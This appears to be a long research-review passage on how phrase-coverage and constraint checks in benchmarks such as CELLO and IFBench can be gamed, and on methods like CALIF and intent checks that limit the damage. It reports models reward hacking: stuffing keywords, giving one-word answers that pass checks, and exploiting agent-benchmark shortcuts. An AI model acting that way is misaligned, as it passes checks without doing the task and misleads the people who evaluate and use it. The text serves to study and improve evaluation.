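Requiring longer phrases, such as "magnitude: 4.3", would catch the swap, but it would also reject a good sentence about "a 4.3 magnitude earthquake". It would be better to compare the value in each JSON field with the correct value. CELLO's program already tries to read the response as JSON, so this would take little extra work, though the program would have to allow for different field names. The comparison wouldn't help with summaries, which have no fields.

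### Why longer responses score higher

Coverage measures recall, the share of required items that a response contains. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the response that is correct or relevant. Adding text can therefore raise coverage but never lower it.

The effect is easy to estimate for phrases that turn up by chance. If a phrase has a small probability k of appearing at each word of a response, the probability that it is still missing after L words is (1 − k)^L, or approximately exp(−kL). Expected coverage is then

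1 − exp(−kL)

With k = 0.002, or about one appearance every 500 words, expected coverage rises quickly with length.

| Length in words | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 |

This rate is plausible for words like "magnitude" in a text about earthquakes, but far too high for "06:53", which a model would almost never write by accident. Most lists contain both kinds of phrase, which weakens the effect. If half the phrases have a rate of 0.004 and the other half never appear by chance, the average rate is still 0.002, but expected coverage at 1,000 words is only 0.49.

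Length also raises expected coverage when a model takes its facts from the article. Suppose an article contains 20 facts and the list covers six of them. A summary that mentions five of the 20 at random has an expected coverage of 0.25, and one that mentions 15 at random has 0.75. The longer summary contains more information, but it reflects no better judgment about what matters.

Automatic essay scoring has a similar weakness. Shah and Singla (2020) found that scores didn't fall when they changed up to 25% of an essay by adding unrelated content, and that such content raised scores on average. Those systems learn from essays that people have marked, so they may reward length directly, whereas coverage rewards it only when the extra words include another required phrase.

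A count limit could discourage long responses, but only 108 of CELLO's 523 instructions have one. According to figures from He and colleagues, 106 of those are writing or brainstorming instructions. None of the 197 summarization and question-answering instructions has a limit. Not all 108 limits discourage long responses, because some set a minimum length or a number of items.

### Length limits, precision and forbidden phrases

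A defender of coverage could reply that other checks, most obviously a length limit, can make up for these gaps. Under CELLO's rule, a 1,000-word response scores 0.1 when the limit is 100 words.

Whether the length score deters padding depends on how many other criteria apply. Suppose a model includes phrases only by chance, with k = 0.002, and CELLO averages the criteria equally. If the instruction has a limit of 100 words and one list of phrases, padding a response from 100 to 1,000 words lowers its score from 0.59 to 0.48. With two lists, the same padding raises the score from 0.45 to 0.61, ignoring the copy penalty. At least 12 of CELLO's multi-turn writing instructions have a count limit and both lists. Multiplying the length score by coverage would remove the advantage of padding, since the longer response would then score about 0.09 on each list and the shorter one 0.18.

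A maximum length would not catch the bare list, which has only 16 words. A strict limit may encourage responses like it, because a model has to fit the same phrases into fewer words. OpenAI's o3 came close to writing such a list in IFScale, where required words made up more than a quarter of its longest reports.

Precision works well against padding. A simple version is the share of a response's words that belong to required phrases, so a 1,000-word response that contains all 16 required words has a precision of 0.016. But the bare list and both records have a precision of 1. The 28-word denial has a precision of 0.57, and a true account of the earthquake in ordinary sentences would score about the same. This measure therefore penalizes ordinary prose whether it is true or false. A more useful version would measure the share of statements that are true, but a program can't do that by matching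 strings.

The last option is to deduct points for forbidden phrases. Forbidding "no earthquake" would catch the denial in the table, but not one that called the earthquake a hoax. Forbidding every "no" or "not" would penalize a correct summary that says there were no casualties. Wrong values are also hard to list in advance, since any of the day's 1,439 minutes other than 06:53 would be wrong.

Forbidden phrases are more effective when the article contains the likely wrong answers. Suppose the article also describes an aftershock at 09:20 with a magnitude of 2.8, and the user asks only about the main earthquake. A test builder could require "06:53" and "4.3" and forbid "09:20" and "2.8". A response that listed every number in the article would lose points, but a response would not be penalized for mixing up the main earthquake's magnitude and depth. A good response would also lose points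 if it helpfully mentioned the aftershock's time or magnitude.

### Nonsense answers in automatic marking

In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of failure in programs that mark students' short answers. They used ten school questions on science and English, including one that asks how pandas in China resemble koalas in Australia and how both differ from pythons. They trained two scoring systems on real answers that people had marked. One was a simple classifier that used the answer's length and short sequences of its characters and words, and the other was a neural network that processed the words in order.

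They then generated 25,000 wrong answers. Some were random letters or words, and some were sequences from a general collection of English texts or from students' answers to the same question. Others were lists of relevant nouns, correct answers with their words shuffled, or fluent text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An answer counted as accepted if it got any credit.

The simple classifier accepted about 23% of these answers on average and the neural network about 47%. Both accepted more when the words came from answers to the same question. Shuffled answers were the hardest for the simple classifier to reject, and their acceptance reached 60%. Each system accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters on the question where it did worst.

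An automatic scorer gave full marks to the meaningless answer "nswvtnvakgxpm". Ding and colleagues traced this to pairs of letters such as "ns", "nv" and "kg". The first two probably came from words like "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a unit that students would naturally use. A program that checks for required phrases by substring matching would make the same mistake if "kg" were on its list.

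Coverage detects some kinds of nonsense better than others. Random letters would rarely contain a phrase as long as "Haicheng City", so they would score close to zero. But if all the required phrases are single words, a shuffled answer always has the same coverage as the original. The trained systems did better than coverage on shuffled answers because they rejected at least some of them.

The researchers also tried to repair the systems. Adding information about grammar to the simple classifier raised its rejection rate by less than two percentage points. When they removed single words and character sequences, leaving only length and sequences of two to five words, it rejected nearly all nonsense of most kinds. It still accepted some of the answers built from real word sequences, but fewer than 40%. This change is similar to requiring longer phrases in a coverage list and has a similar drawback,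 because students who misspell a word in a correct answer lose credit. The best compromise was to add shuffled answers to the training data as examples of wrong answers.

### A larger test in four languages

In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with three of the questions in English, German, French and Spanish. They generated 468,000 wrong answers and tested them on a classifier much like Ding and colleagues' simple one, trained separately for each question and set of answers.

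One method imitates a student who copies words from the question and its accompanying material in random order. The table shows how often the classifier gave these answers at least some credit.

| Answers used for training | Chemistry question | Plastics question | Physics question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, high school students | 1% | 24% | 76% |
| English, paid online workers | 0% | 4% | 54% |
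| German | 0% | 67% | 52% |
| French | 1% | 60% | 53% |
| Spanish | 39% | 75% | 72% |

The results vary so much that no single acceptance rate describes the problem. A developer who tested only the chemistry question in German would have concluded that the system was safe.

Lists of nouns from the question did much worse than in the bare-list example. All but two badly trained versions of the classifier rejected at least 98.5% of them. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suggest this may be because the lists had only six or seven words. A trained classifier can learn that good answers are longer, whereas coverage gives full credit to any list that contains every required phrase, however short.

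The two badly trained versions had each learned from 300 English answers, of which only 14% and 17% scored zero. Both gave credit to nearly all the nonsense built from general texts, even when it was in German, French or Spanish. The extent of the problem wasn't obvious from their performance on real answers and became clear only when the researchers tested them on nonsense.

The researchers also took answers that people had marked as completely wrong and inserted random adjectives, which made them longer but no more correct. The classifier trained on high school students' answers gave credit to 6% of these on the chemistry question and 66% on the physics question. According to Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, Willms and Padó (2022) found in *A Transformer for SAG* that repeating a wrong answer once or twice could also make a newer type of neural network mark it as correct.

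Graders based on large language models have partly overcome this. In the system that *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examines, duplicated text generally lowered the score. But *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a model that marked many irrelevant answers as partially correct. The evaluators in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) rated shuffled answers and those that didn't address the question lower, but not close to zero.

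### Agents that do nothing or list everything

Some tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also check the final response for an expected string, a method called substring matching. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten well-known ones. For substring matching, the checklist covers whether the test handles words like "not", whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, and whether the expected string is too complex to guess. Two of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench and WebArena, used substring matching, and both failed all three checks.

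In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. To pass a task, the agent must leave the company's database in the correct state, and for some tasks its replies must also contain certain text. Zhu and colleagues tested two agents that made no attempt to help the customer.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

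A real agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than either of these.

String matching explains only a small part of the airline result. Some tasks ask for something the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Printing all the data added two percentage points for the airline and 3.6 for the shop. These gains came from tasks where the expected text was in the database and could be as short as "4".

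WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses substring matching on some tasks, so it accepts a response that contains the expected string however much irrelevant material comes with it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and the errors of a model judge that accepted empty replies together overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The effect is modest because WebArena applies substring matching to only some of its tasks, whereas coverage of required phrases determines far more of a CELLO score.

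A closer parallel to keyword stuffing comes from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test that Zhu and colleagues helped repair. For one type of attack, the scoring program checked whether a certain command appeared in the database's log. The command could appear there without running, just as a summary can contain "November 14, 2008" without saying that the earthquake happened then. This check overstated performance by 32.5%.

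Audits from 2026 found larger problems, though most have little to do with matching strings. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that a model with no ability in the relevant field could score at or near 100% on the agent benchmarks it examined, often because the scoring program relied on files or output that the agent could change. A coverage benchmark avoids this problem if it keeps its lists and scoring program where the model cannot access them.

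It is harder to find out how often benchmarks pass bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 agent runs, but all were recorded failures, so it can only estimate how often benchmarks fail good work. For CELLO, someone would have to read a sample of high-coverage responses and count the wrong ones.

An easier safeguard is to report the scores of trivial agents, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed did so. CELLO's builders could add a program that prints only the names, dates and numbers in the input text. If it scored 0.6 on input-dependent phrases, readers would know that a model's score of 0.65 was weak evidence that it had followed the instructions.

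### Deliberate stuffing and honest mistakes

The bare list looks like keyword stuffing, but a weak model might write it by interpreting "extract all earthquake-related information" as a request for keywords. The swapped record looks like an honest mistake. A model could produce either response with or without trying to raise its score, and coverage would be the same.

The 34 models in CELLO's original study probably did little deliberate stuffing of required phrases. They weren't given the lists of phrases, and the instructions didn't mention how a program would score the responses. The greater risk was that a model would repeat all the right names and numbers without relating them correctly. In IFScale, by contrast, the prompt contains every required word, so a model can easily prioritize including the words over writing a good report.

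As models get better at reading, they should misunderstand fewer of a benchmark's prompts, but they may more often stuff responses with the required phrases, particularly if developers reward them for passing the checks.

We also can't tell from a benchmark's flaws alone whether a particular model exploited them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines AutoLab, a set of tasks for AI agents, and finds shortcuts that could earn points in 24 of them. Several agents completed such tasks by doing the work instead. The paper argues that the benchmark still needs repair, because its validity shouldn't depend on agents choosing to ignore a shortcut.

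One way to test for deliberate stuffing is to give a model the same instruction twice, once as usual and once with a note that a program will count key phrases. If the note led the model to replace sentences with lists of names and numbers, that would suggest stuffing. If the model swapped the magnitude and depth both times, it more likely misread the article.

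## What happens when models are ranked or trained on such checks

Developers use constraint checks to rank models and, increasingly, to train them. When a check passes a response that doesn't answer the request, one benchmark score ends up slightly too high. The same error does more damage in training, because the model learns to write more responses like that one.

### How a check becomes a reward

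In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. To train a model on constraint checks, developers take a request and add constraints that a program can verify. The model writes several responses, and the program scores each one. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

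Suppose a user wants an email containing five keywords, and the model writes eight drafts. Two contain all five and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the model a little more likely to write emails like the two that passed. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes an early use of this method, which improved the IFEval results of a model with 8 billion parameters. The method can only work if some drafts pass, but a model with several tries often gets one right. In *VerIF* (2025), the success rate of two models on IFEval rose by more than 20% when they had 64 tries at each prompt instead of one.

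When a request has several constraints, the reward can be the fraction of them that the response meets. *VISA* (2026) uses this fraction to train models on instructions about images. If each constraint required the response to include one particular phrase, the reward would equal coverage.

Reward hacking is when a model, deliberately or not, earns a higher reward through behavior its developers didn't want. If one of the eight drafts is just the five keywords in a row, it scores 1, and training reinforces it as much as a good email. Such drafts may be rare at first, but they could become common because listing five keywords is easier than writing an email that includes them all.

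Ranking models can have a similar but weaker effect. The Tulu 3 team tested its models at regular intervals during training and chose the 8-billion-parameter version that did best on IFEval and a mathematics benchmark. Choosing by score favors any version that has learned a shortcut, even if the benchmark was never used as a reward.

### IFBench and the flower shop

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench because they suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's types of constraint. IFBench adds 58 new types to 300 requests, most of which come from real users' conversations with chatbots. Four of the new types involve a given keyword, and each also specifies where the keyword must appear or how often.

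A response can fail a keyword rule by using the keyword too many times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows a model's response to a prompt that requires the word "labyrinth" five times. The model wrote "labyrinth within labyrinth" five times in a row and used the word 13 times in all, so it failed.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on constraint checks, using IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 compares two models' answers to ordinary requests and measures how often a judge model prefers those of the model being tested.

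| Benchmark | Before | Trained on checks | Trained on checks and a quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone raised the model's scores on both constraint benchmarks, including from 79.3% to 95.4% on IFEval's keyword constraints. But when GPT-4.1 rated responses to the benchmark requests without considering the constraints, it gave the trained model lower ratings than the original. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to prioritize the constraint over the task.

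Their extreme example is a mathematics problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every one-yuan price cut sells another 25 pots. The user asks which cut gives the highest profit. The user also wants the word "interview" at least five times, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model repeated the five required words in bold and didn't attempt the problem.

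This is keyword stuffing, and it would get full marks on coverage for the five words. The example is contrived, since "shoulder" has nothing to do with flowers. Required phrases in CELLO usually belong in a good answer, so including them is less likely to conflict with answering.

To reduce the problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a rating from a reward model. A response that met a constraint gained 1 point if the reward model rated it above 7, roughly the average rating, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The added rating recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

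### Higher pass rates and worse answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined the same conflict in leading models. They measured constraint satisfaction as the percentage of IFBench prompts for which the response met every constraint under the loose rule. Separately, they had three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request, and used the average rating as the measure of quality.

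Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models tested with and without the constraints answered well when given the request alone. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of their responses, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33 when it received only the request. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 but passed the program's check. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis judges instruction following only by whether responses satisfy the constraints in IFBench, so a ranking of this kind would count the reply as a success.

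A correlation among finished models doesn't show what caused it, because the models differ in many other ways. The OLMo 3 family of open models allows a closer comparison, since its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also included tasks other than constraint following, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on constraints.

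Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models themselves, on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. They used two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table gives averages over these five settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge. CALIF is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
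|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the checks alone lowered quality in every setting. The trained models often gave very short answers. When one was asked to define four musical forms in a list with a special separator, it wrote only the four names and the separator. When asked to explain what a Python function does without using any word more than five times, it replied "config". Both replies passed the check but got 1 out of 10 for quality.

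### Whether the constraints are to blame

Some instructions can't be followed without a loss of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Nobody could write a very good summary under that rule. But a long explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so the difficulty of the constraint doesn't explain DeepSeek's answer.

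Hard constraints themselves don't explain all of the decline in the trained models' quality either. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts that a model passed both before and after training on checks alone. Quality on these prompts fell by an average of 1.26 points, even though the original model had already met the constraints. In the Python function example, the original model met the word limit with a good explanation, rated 7, while the trained model answered with one word. On prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that drop may be due to the constraints themselves.

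The ratings are another possible source of error. Pyatkin and colleagues had their judge rate each response against the request without the constraint, and Yoon and colleagues used the same grading prompt. A judge that isn't shown the instruction to put an emoji after every sentence might mark the emojis down. This could exaggerate the decline where a model has newly learned to follow the constraint. It should matter less where the original response also followed it, since both responses would have the emojis.

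The researchers also used three benchmarks whose grading covers both the constraints and the answer. In 45 comparisons between an original and a trained model, training on checks alone improved the score in only 14, while CALIF improved it in 40. Model judges graded these benchmarks too, but the result makes it unlikely that hidden constraints account for the whole decline.

The experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. They also provide little evidence about required phrases in particular. Quality fell most on IFBench's word-level constraints, but those mainly concern letters, syllables and word lengths.

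### How CALIF limits the damage

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, adds a small bonus for responses that still look like answers to the request. It starts from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The first term on the right is higher when the response meets the constraints, and the usual reward includes only this term. The second term is higher when the model might plausibly write the response after seeing the request alone. A model asked to explain a Python function would almost never reply "config", so the second term is very low for that reply.

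CALIF estimates the second term by averaging the log probability that the original model gives each token. For the smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning, this average was −1.50 before training, or a typical probability of about 22% per token. After training on checks alone, it fell to −5.91, or about 0.3%.

Simply rewarding a higher likelihood creates a new shortcut, because repetitive text is easy to predict. CALIF instead rewards a range:

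1. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The original model calculates how likely each response is given only the request. The first likelihood is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound.
3. During training, the original model calculates the likelihood of every new response in the same way.
4. A response below the lower bound gets the ordinary reward for the constraints it meets. A response between the bounds gets that reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint. A response above the upper bound gets zero.

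If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, no response gets the bonus, and responses above the upper bound still get zero.

Here is how the rule would treat four invented responses to a request with two constraints, if the bounds were −1.5 and −0.9.

| Response | Average log-likelihood | Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | −1.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Bare list of words | −5.0 | 2 | 1 |
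| Full answer | −1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Repetitive text | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |

With the bonus, the full answer scores higher than the bare list when both meet the constraints, but the bare list still scores higher than a full answer that misses one. CALIF therefore reduces the incentive to write bare lists but doesn't remove it, which is consistent with the small decline of 0.28 points on prompts that its models newly passed.

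Yoon and colleagues tested each part of the method on the smallest model.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

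Without the lower bound, answers became even shorter than with checks alone. When the bonus kept growing, they became long and repetitive, and their quality was the lowest of all. A more familiar safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior, but a penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, close to its starting value.

CALIF takes less compute than a model judge because it doesn't need a second model during training. The researchers also tried giving the bonus for a high rating from a judge. With a larger judge, the Tulu 3 model scored higher on quality than it did under CALIF (5.43 versus 5.23) but lower on constraint satisfaction (26.89 versus 29.78).

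### Trap instructions and a check of intent

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, looked for shortcuts directly by writing trap instructions, which offer an easy way to pass without doing the task. One asks for a blog post's title in double angle brackets and shows the format as `<<title>>`. A program that only looks for the brackets would accept a response that copies this placeholder. Other traps catch dummy list entries, a character repeated to reach a required count, and section markers copied with nothing under them.

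The shortcut rate is the percentage of trap instructions that produce at least one of these patterns. Guo and colleagues kept the traps out of the reward because a model might otherwise learn to avoid those particular patterns while finding other shortcuts.

To fix this, they add a separate check of intent. A judge, usually Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, receives the response and the instruction with its strict constraints removed, then decides whether the response does what the user wanted. The response gets a reward of 1 if it passes both this check and the ordinary ones, and 0 otherwise. A bare list that meets every constraint therefore gets 0 unless the judge wrongly passes it.

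The intent check cut the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A model trained using only the programmed checks had a shortcut rate that peaked at 65.74%. A version trained without the intent check often took shortcuts but scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with the check, so someone comparing models by IFEval alone would have chosen it.

None of the traps tests for required keywords, so these rates don't measure keyword stuffing, but one failure from training without the intent check resembles it. The user asked how different ligands affect the light-related properties of lanthanide complexes, and wanted a table with columns for ligand type, observed changes in luminescence, and quantum yield. The response also had to contain the word "assistant". The model wrote that "assistant is a very helpful resource for chemical studies" and continued in the same way. It gave no chemistry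 and no table, but mentioned "observed changes in luminescence" and "quantum yield". If the three column names were the required phrases, its coverage would be 0.67.

### Rewards based on hidden phrases

The model could see the words it had to include in the flower shop and "assistant" examples, so these examples apply directly to task-prescribed phrases. They apply only by analogy to input-dependent phrases, which are hidden from the model. None of these studies trained a model on CELLO's lists, but three other studies rewarded models for matching words they couldn't see.

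*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name emotions in its own words and rewards it for matching a reference list. The scoring ignores synonyms, so extra words don't lower the score and each new one might match. Training led the model to produce long lists of emotions, exploiting the same advantage that coverage gives to padding.

To fix this, the researchers proposed multiplying the reward by one of three length penalties. If the reference has 4 words and the model lists 16, the first penalty cuts the reward to 1/(16 − 4 + 1), or about 8%, of its original value, the second to 4/16, or 25%, and the third to log 4/log 16, or 50%.

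Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended mainly on the form of the response and favored refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning visual evidence, again checked by keywords, and penalized invented details. They used a large model to judge how many responses were reward hacking.

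| Model size (parameters) | Form only | Reference keywords added | Visual keywords added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Matching reference keywords helped at every size, probably because a model could no longer do well by refusing everything. Adding visual keywords made the results somewhat worse at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute this to keyword stuffing, since a model could earn the points by naming likely objects without using the image. In a separate test with charts, where a model judge checked the visual evidence, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used different tasks as well as a different check, so it only partly supports blaming the keywords.

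Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best evidence for phrase rewards in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out the key points of good reference answers and a few keywords for each, then rewarded models for including those keywords. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 35.6 to 41.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 37.1 to 55.8 on Arena-Hard, both of which use a model as the judge. By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues' training on constraints had lowered their Tulu 3 model's AlpacaEval 2 score.

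One likely reason for the difference is that the keywords came from good answers to the same request, so including them usually meant saying something relevant. The scoring is also stricter than coverage. For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the response and in the reference, in order and with repeats, and finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists. It then divides the length of that sequence by the length of the longer list.

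Suppose the reference answer mentions "4.3", "Haicheng City" and "06:53" in that order. A response that repeats the three phrases twice contains six keywords and shares a sequence of three with the reference, so it scores 0.5, although its coverage is 1. A response with the three in reverse order scores 0.33. A good sentence can also lose points if it gives the time first, which lowers its score to 0.67. To allow for this, Jiang and colleagues use three reference answers and take the best match for each key point.

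A bare list of the keywords in the right order would get full marks for content. But content is only half of the reward, and the other half comes from checks on length, formatting and other features of style. If the reference answer was a few paragraphs long, a list of a dozen words would probably fail most of those checks.

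## Phrase coverage compared with human and model judges

A model trained on a check can learn to pass it without answering the request. Researchers can separately test how well phrase coverage works on responses from models that weren't trained to score well on it. They can have people grade these responses carefully, without seeing the coverage scores, and then compare the grades with the scores.

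Agreement on individual responses shows how far a reader can trust a single score. Agreement on the ranking of models is easier to achieve, because errors that lower every model's score equally leave the order unchanged.

He and colleagues report neither for CELLO. Their annotators had to agree on which phrases belonged on the lists, but the paper has no human grades of the models' responses. It compares CELLO with other benchmarks to show that CELLO separates smaller models better. That is useful, but a test of response length might also separate the models without measuring understanding.

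The missing study would be fairly small. Two people grading 400 responses each, at two minutes per response, would need about 27 hours in total. If their verdicts matched coverage in 90% of cases, the margin of error on that figure would be about three percentage points.

### Answer keys in question answering

The closest test of coverage is in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues, 2000), which describes a program called Qaviar that grades short answers against a key. Qaviar drops common words, reduces the others to their stems, and calculates the share of the key's words that appear in the response. When the question is who coined the term El Niño, the key is "Peruvian fishermen". The response "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of the two words, so it scores 0.5. Qaviar passes any response that scores above a chosen threshold.

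The researchers ran Qaviar on 37,927 responses from the 1999 question-answering contest at TREC, NIST's series of search system evaluations. Human assessors had already judged every response. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the assessors judged a response correct at each level of coverage.

| Share of key words found | Responses | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,045 | 1% |
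| 0.01 to 0.25 | 361 | 10% |
| 0.26 to 0.50 | 2,146 | 35% |
| 0.51 to 0.75 | 282 | 39% |
| 0.76 to 0.99 | 66 | 92% |
| 1 | 5,027 | 89% |

Full coverage was good evidence that an answer was correct, and zero coverage was very good evidence that it was wrong. Partial coverage was much less informative. Answers in the key averaged about two words, so half coverage often meant half a name. "Abraham" and "Lincoln" each score 0.5 against "Abraham Lincoln", although most readers would accept only the surname. In CELLO, half coverage more often means half the facts, so its partial scores may be more meaningful than Qaviar's.

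Qaviar agreed with the assessors on 93% to 95% of responses, depending on the threshold. But a program that rejected every response would have agreed on 85%, because that many were wrong. At a threshold of 0.25, Qaviar accepted 6.6% of the wrong responses and rejected 6.4% of the correct ones.

Qaviar also ranked the 41 competing entries in nearly the same order as the official results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.920 on Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of entries. If there were no ties, Qaviar reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs. A single human assessor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.956 with the official ranking, which was based on three assessors' verdicts. That is about 18 reversed pairs.

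Two features of the test helped Qaviar. The annotator who wrote the key had read responses that the assessors accepted, so the key was not independent of their judgments. The contest also limited responses to 50 or 250 bytes, roughly 8 or 40 words, which left little room for padding. Breck and colleagues note that responses of varying length would also need a measure of precision.

They examined 72 disagreements between Qaviar and the assessors from a random sample of 990 responses. They attributed 38 to errors by Qaviar, half of which involved numbers or dates, and seven to errors by the assessors. The other 27 were hard to judge. In some disagreements, the response contained part of the answer without answering the question. For example, one question was who fired Maria Ybarra from a job with the San Diego council. The answer was Bruce Henderson, and a response that mentioned "Henderson's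 top assistant" contained half of the answer but didn't name who fired her.

### Disagreement between people

Human grades vary too, which limits how closely any program can match them. In *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered a question, but that the comparison of systems was stable.

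Human judgments of answers are hard to reuse. In document search, every document has an identifier, so a program can recognize one that an assessor has already judged, but a new question-answering system may return a string that no assessor has seen. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* offers patterns that match known correct answers, but calls them only a partial solution. According to *Evaluating Question Answering Systems Using FAQ Answer Injection*, the patterns usually accept too much, so a person may still need to inspect the matches.

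*A comparison of human and computer marking of short free-text student responses* (Butcher and Jordan, 2010) measured how much human markers disagreed on science questions at the Open University in Britain. Students answered seven questions in a sentence of up to about 20 words. Six tutors and a computer program marked between 92 and 248 answers to each question as right or wrong. The researchers then compared those marks with those of the question author, who marked without seeing anyone else's decisions.

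On all seven questions, the program agreed with the author more often than the average tutor did. Its agreement ranged from 89.4% on the most open-ended question to 99.5% on the most tightly constrained, while the tutors' averages ranged from 83.2% to 98.9%. One tutor rejected "From molten rock that has cooled and solidified" because the model answer used "magma" and the tutor didn't know that magma is molten rock. Another accepted "Through cooling of molten rock" but rejected "When molten rock is cooled".

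These figures are for a program that analyzes the grammar of an answer. Butcher and Jordan also tested two keyword-based programs and found that one, OpenMark, was about as accurate. Carefully designed keyword rules can therefore mark one-sentence answers about as well as a tutor.

The comparison favored the program somewhat, because the author who supplied the reference verdicts knew its marking rules well. The author had also revised those rules after reading real answers, which took more than a day for some questions. That would be hard to do for the 414 CELLO instructions with input-dependent phrases.

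### Answers written for a different marker

Neither group of respondents had much reason to tailor their answers to a keyword program. People graded the TREC entries, so the systems' builders gained nothing by matching Qaviar's key. The Open University quizzes were practice exercises that didn't count toward a grade.

This matters because coverage relies on required phrases being more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, and the required phrases appear in 90 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Coverage then matches a perfect human grader's verdict on 90% of the responses. If the writers of half the wrong responses add all the required phrases, the program accepts 55 wrong responses instead of 10, and agreement falls to 67.5%, although neither the program nor the list has changed.

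Even ordinary students may write differently when they expect a computer rather than a person to mark their work. For this reason, *Online interactive assessment with short free-text questions and tailored feedback* questions the practice of developing marking software on students' answers to paper tests.

An agreement figure therefore applies only to the kind of responses that researchers measured. If a developer trains a model on coverage, agreement has to be measured again on the trained model's responses.

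### Yes-or-no questions about each requirement

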